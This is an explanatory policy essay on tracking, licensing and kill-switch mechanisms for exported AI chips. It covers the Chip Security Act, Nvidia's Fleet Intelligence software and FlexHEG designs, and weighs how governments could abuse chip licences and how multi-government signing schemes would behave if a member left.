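In the United States, the debate has centred on the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The early text required location checks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposed the bill, it also told the Commerce Department to study other mechanisms that would verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off.

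FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In June one of the sponsors, Huizenga (2026), offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment gives the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way to find out whether someone has illegally diverted an exported AI chip. Regular inspections of the data centre would count, as would statements from a trusted American company that it still controls its chips, so the method need not be a function of the chip. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could require manufacturers and sellers to supply the information.

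Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the department to require features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need new hardware. An earlier draft apparently went further and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Huizenga's version also tells the department to study methods of preventing "unauthorized use" within two years, and lets it require improved mechanisms later. The passage on kill switches would make it awkward for a future administration to require them, but would not clearly forbid it.

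By mid-July the Senate was preparing to put the Chip Security Act into its own defence package, along with two other bills that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the congressional leaders needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December the final text was still to come and Congress had not voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law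 in some form.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a physicist and is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence, but the Act left this out. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

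### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence of a back door in the H20, and Nvidia denied there was one.

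Five days later Nvidia published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It distinguished this from optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

Nvidia has since moved closer to Congress's position on tracking. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets these customers prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

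This does not break Nvidia's promise about kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence reports on chips and does not stop them. Nvidia's distinction between a back door and an optional feature was a good one in 2025, but it is harder to apply to software that a company must run to buy the chips.

### The case for tracking and the case against

Supporters mainly want to stop smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." Tracking might also allow more trade, because the United States would have less reason to restrict sales to a third country if it could see that chips there stayed there. Huizenga's text asks the Commerce Department to recommend relaxing restrictions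 in this way.

The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him the opposite in private. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, according to Newsroom America. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, complains that the trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone may deploy it worldwide. The complaint is fair for location checks, which exist and rely on simple physics, but it would be less fair for off-switches, which nobody has built at scale.

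The strength of the security objection also depends on the mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that tracking could create new weaknesses in American chips. Any added software can have faults, and a record of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies. But a chip that signs a challenge exposes little more than its attestation feature already does. A licence check is far more dangerous, because an attacker who tampered with it could stop hospitals, banks and armies from using their computers.

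Opponents also fear that foreign customers will buy from other suppliers. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest reported quarter, from less advanced chips, although it has told investors to expect nothing from that market. The risk is larger in countries that are free to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, which may not want the US government to have a list of their data centres. Huizenga's text requires a yearly assessment of foreign competitors and lets the department waive the rules if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage.

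O'Gara and colleagues support these mechanisms for a more ambitious reason. Rival states may race to build dangerous systems because neither can tell whether the other is holding back, and reliable reports from chips could reassure both. The Chip Security Act would give China no information about American training runs, because it covers only exported chips and exempts those in the United States. Ansari also considers the mechanisms that an agreement between rival states would need, such as secure metering, to be among the least mature.

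An agreement would also face a difficulty if the chips came from Nvidia, because China would have to trust reports from chips that an American company designed and certified. In 2025 China summoned Nvidia over an alleged back door in its chips, though China has never shown that the back door exists. The United States would have the same doubts about Chinese chips.

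## Whether chip-based AI governance could be abused, and what would limit it

In 2025, China suspected that Nvidia's chips contained a hidden off-switch. A licensing scheme would openly build one into chips, and the concern would be who controls it. A government might introduce licences to prevent dangerous AI and later use them against foreign rivals or domestic critics. Supporters of chip controls reply that AI could concentrate power even more if nobody can limit it.

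### How a government could abuse chip licences

If most of the world's AI chips needed regularly renewed licences to run, whoever signed the licences could stop most of the world's AI computing. No such scheme exists, and older chips would keep working without licences for years, but researchers have proposed steps towards one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests requiring new chips to prove their location to function. It also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would rent chips in large data centres instead. This would give governments fewer sites to monitor, but a small laboratory that lost its cloud account would have no chips of its own.

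The signer would also have to use this power for something other than safety. Governments already bargain with access to chips. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 it announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Chinese companies had been working with data centres in countries outside the export ban, many of them in Southeast Asia (Wright, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, 2026). Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to bring China into an agreement on the pace of AI development. Export controls are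 not an abuse in themselves, but a government that uses them this way would be tempted by a tool that works on chips already sold.

There is less evidence that a government would use licences against domestic critics, who seldom own AI chips. It could more easily threaten the company whose chatbot they use. Apple removed apps at the demand of China and Russia when its sales or staff were at risk, and an AI company that needed a new licence every few days would risk its whole business by refusing such a demand. Ansari adds that established AI companies could capture the regulator and use it to hold back academic and open-source research.

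Even a trustworthy signer could lose control of its key. A court made Lavabit surrender its keys, and hackers stole one of Microsoft's. If a government holds the key, an election could pass it to a more reckless administration.

Finally, chip owners would have to lack an alternative. A data centre without a licence could not turn to another signer and would have to replace its hardware. A second large supplier that did not require licences would give owners an alternative, but it would also weaken the scheme, since anyone planning something dangerous could buy from that supplier too. Covering more of the world's chips would therefore make licensing more effective against reckless developers but leave anyone the signer treats unfairly with fewer alternatives.

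### The danger of having no limits

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts only five companies that control the general-purpose models many other applications depend on. A lead in AI may also grow by itself, because better AI helps build the next generation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that a leading state could become impossible to catch and could undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. It adds that if a country's military consists largely of AI, whoever controls those systems effectively controls the country. On this view, refusing to build any controls into chips leaves power with whoever gets furthest ahead in AI.

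The reply works only if rivals would keep an agreement to hold back. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two states, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race, or a catastrophe, is worth 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state that breaks the agreement first can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × p = 1.35p, where p is its probability of winning if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if this exceeds 1, which requires p to be above 0.74. If the other side notices quickly and starts racing too, p should stay closer to one half.

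The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2, cheating is the better choice once p exceeds 0.56. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a rival than perish in a catastrophe, so giving both outcomes a value of 0 makes cheating look less attractive than it is. The model still shows why fast, reliable reports from chips could help keep the peace.

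The danger of an AI race is a good argument for limits that rivals can check on each other, but a poor one for giving a single state the key that controls everyone's chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers selling the most advanced chips first to a single project led by the United States and its allies, but concedes that this would concentrate power further by reducing the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

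### How far the comparison with website certificates holds

Chip licences would resemble website certificates in several ways. Four American organisations largely decide which certificate authorities browsers trust, and one American company designs most AI chips. A court could order a licence signer to sign or refuse a licence, as it could order a certificate authority to sign or refuse a certificate. Sanctions would probably apply to licences too. GlobalSign, a certificate authority, stopped serving sanctioned Russian companies, and an American licence signer could hardly keep serving them unless the law made an exception.

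However, certificates protect ordinary people's private messages, while AI chips belong mostly to companies and governments. These owners have lawyers and money, and states can retaliate, so they can resist abuse better than a Gmail user in Iran could. A false certificate also lets an interceptor read passwords, whereas a licence key doesn't let its holder read what a chip is working on. The licence requests could still leak something. Petrie estimates that they send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which might worry the operators of data centres that are deliberately cut off from the internet. A refused licence also affects everyone who depends on the data centre, and they may have no say in the dispute.

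The key in a licensed chip is also permanent, unlike a root on a browser's trust list. A government therefore cannot make the manufacturer replace the original signers' key with its own, which helps as long as those signers deserve trust. If they stop deserving it, the owner still has to rely on them until the chip wears out. Petrie's calculations assume five years of use, and most democracies hold an election within that time.

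The most serious difference from web certificates is that licensed chips have no independent party deciding which keys to trust. When Kazakhstan tried to read its citizens' traffic, browser makers rejected its root certificate. A chip's manufacturer chooses the accepted keys before the sale, and nobody can remove them afterwards. If the manufacturer and the signer are in the same country, one government can put pressure on both. One advantage of having no such independent party is that no company can exempt a favoured customer from an agreement, as Mozilla briefly did for the Dutch government.

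On balance, certificates are a more dangerous tool for spying and licences a more dangerous tool for exclusion.

### Reports, common rules and individual permits

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposed design meant to let rival states check each other's use of AI. It places a second processor, called the guarantee processor, beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor can sign statements about what the chip has done and block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie wrote the third report in a series for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They compare three ways to use the design, which give governments very different amounts of power.

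| | What the chip does | Who could stop it | How a cheat might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Proves claims about its work when the owner agrees | Nobody, through the chip | Hide the chip and stop reporting |
| Agreed ruleset | Refuses work that breaks rules common to all chips | The states that sign new rules, acting together | Find a flaw and escape rules that still bind others |
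| Discretionary control | Works only with permission for that device or place | Whoever grants permission | Steal the key or break the lock |

If chips are used only for verification, the owner knows what each report will reveal and can refuse to make it. Aarne and Petrie conclude that this would not make it significantly easier for governments to abuse their power. That is true of the chip itself, but a government could fine or imprison an owner who refused. A bank similarly penalises refusal when it rejects phones without an acceptable attestation. Still, an owner who refuses can keep using the chips while a court considers the case, which a licensing system would not allow.

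After a chip is sold to verify AI work, a government could turn it into one that restricts that work. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple present privacy as the main attraction of verification hardware, because a developer could prove that a model passed a safety test without handing the model to an inspector. But their guarantee processor can also "optionally" enforce rules, and they want it to accept software updates, including changes to the rules. It would be difficult to remove the processor's ability to block work, because it sits in the path of the AI chip's data to make its reports reliable. The chip could more simply reject any update that adds enforcement unless the owner has also signed it. A government could still order the owner to sign, but it could not add enforcement without the owner knowing.

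Under an agreed ruleset, every chip might refuse to train a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety tests. The signers would find it harder to single out one laboratory than with individual licences. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a rule that applies to everyone can still be unfair, for example if it slows a type of chip that mainly one country uses.

Rules also cannot cover every case, because a chip cannot detect a malicious purpose. The same AI model can search a program for flaws on behalf of the program's owner or an attacker. Someone outside the chip would have to judge such cases, and Aarne and Petrie admit that whoever did so would in effect gain discretionary control.

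Discretionary control can be stronger or weaker. An individual licence lets the signer shut down one university without affecting its neighbour. A region lock lets a chip work only when it is close enough to an approved server, so whoever runs the server can shut down a whole area but cannot choose between the chips in it. This makes it harder to persecute particular users quietly, but it does not protect a country that is itself the target.

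### Minimum rights and open designs

Aarne and Petrie's most useful proposal for protecting individuals is a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. It could let a small group of chips with slow connections to the outside run anything, regardless of the current rules. It could also permanently allow chips to run certain models that the authorities had once approved as safe. A newspaper or a university department with a few chips could then keep working even if every government wanted to stop it. However, Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

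Another possible safeguard is a ratchet, under which rules could only become looser. Owners could ignore any update they disliked, so no future government could impose a harsher rule on their chips. But no one could tighten the rules after discovering a new danger, or force owners to fix a security flaw. A ratchet would suit a scheme that began with very strict rules, perhaps after an accident, and relaxed them as people learned more.

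Restricting the mechanism to certain chips could also limit abuse. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, not on personal communication devices, and think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics chips as well. Exempting personal devices is sensible because the worst known use of signature checks, in North Korea, is on people's own phones and tablets.

None of these promises is worth much if the chip contains a back door. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs are good enough, because their makers built them for lower stakes and rushed them to market. They prefer open designs that outside experts can inspect. Inspection may not settle every doubt, since people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses even in two published encryption standards. A joint project in which each country has to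 justify every design choice would make such weaknesses harder to plant.

If two groups of countries could not work together even on that, each could supply its own guarantee processor for the same device. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from about 5% of the chip's price to about 10%. Neither side could then use a back door to make the device break the rules or report falsely. But either could still shut the device down with a hidden command that made its own processor give a wrong answer and so triggered the lock.

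Aarne and Petrie's last defence of FlexHEG is that governments will not adopt anything like it unless they think AI is about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and governments that think so will impose some kind of oversight anyway. FlexHEG might then be more private and more international than the alternatives. The comparison is fair if the alternative is intrusive inspections. It is less reassuring about licences, because withholding them could stop every data centre in a country at once, which an inspector cannot do.

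### When one government turns authoritarian or leaves

Suppose five governments jointly license the AI chips in their countries. Each chip needs a new licence every few days and accepts one only if enough of the five have signed it. According to Ansari, nobody has implemented a detailed design for approval by several governments, but the effects of different rules are easy to work out.

| Signatures each licence needs | What happens if one government stops cooperating | What that government could do alone |
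|---|---|---|
| All five | Chips in all five countries stop within days | Stop everyone's chips |
| Any three | The other four can keep their own chips running and refuse licences to the fifth | Nothing |
| Any one | It licenses its own chips and carries on | License smuggled chips, but stop nobody else's |

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of the five governments sign a project's license as a protection against abuse, because all five would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. Enforcement would be weak, though, since one government could license a project that the other four considered reckless. Requiring three signatures is a compromise, but three governments could then combine against the other two, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

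If licences need signatures from three of the five governments, one that turns authoritarian but stays in the scheme cannot use them to stop a rival's chips abroad or a critic's chips at home. It can still send the police to unplug the critic's chips, so sharing the key protects people mainly from foreign governments. If each government alone licensed the chips on its own territory, as Aarne and Petrie also consider, the authoritarian government could stop the critic's chips without the police by letting the licence run out and blaming a technical fault.

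A year later this government leaves, but its data centres still send licence requests to the other four. If they refuse, the chips stop within days, including those in hospitals and universities that had no part in the decision. If they keep signing, they lose most of their influence over it. The government may have collected extra licences beforehand, although the others would have seen the requests, and its chips would lose any stored allowance when the power failed. It could also try to break the locks, since it has the chips. Petrie designed the locks mainly to resist a secret project with about a billion dollars, and treats an open attempt by a state as a more ambitious test.

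Chips in the other four countries keep working, but the departed government's public key remains in their circuits. That does little harm at first, because the departed government would need two partners to sign anything. After two more departures, however, the remaining two governments could not license their own chips without a signature from one that had left.

Threshold signing could prevent this, because the chips would contain a single public key for the whole group. When one government left, the other four could create new shares of the matching private key and destroy their old ones. The departed government's share would become useless without any change to the chips. This works only if the others destroy their old shares, because any two that kept them could still sign with the departed government.

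An agreed ruleset would fail more slowly. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all the governments must sign new rules, the rules expire after perhaps three months, and a majority can extend them unchanged. If one of five governments left, the other four could keep extending the old rules, which would still apply to chips everywhere. But they could not change the rules without the departed government's signature, even to repair a security flaw. If that government had found the flaw, it could use it to remove the restrictions on its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted. The others would have to wait for new chips with a different set of keys, or find their own way to remove the restrictions.

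With verification only, the departing government would stop reporting. No hospital would lose its computers, and the other four would know at once that something was wrong. But they could not stop the departing government from using all its chips for the training it had promised to avoid. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably still be more stable, because the others could respond immediately. Its failure would also do the least harm to people who had broken no rule.

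### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

There is no public sign that the American and Chinese governments have discussed verification through chips. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House and the Chinese State Council also announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

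Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced new rules on remote access to chips. China said they promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

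The US government said that Trump and Xi both wanted humans to be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip in a drone might one day prove that the drone needs a human's approval to act. But they call the idea speculative, partly because an army could swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war broke out.

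Researchers have gone further than the governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries could check each other's promises through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. The researchers want both countries to trust the research on these methods as well as the results. They say that practical arrangements will need more testing and that public authorities will need to be involved.
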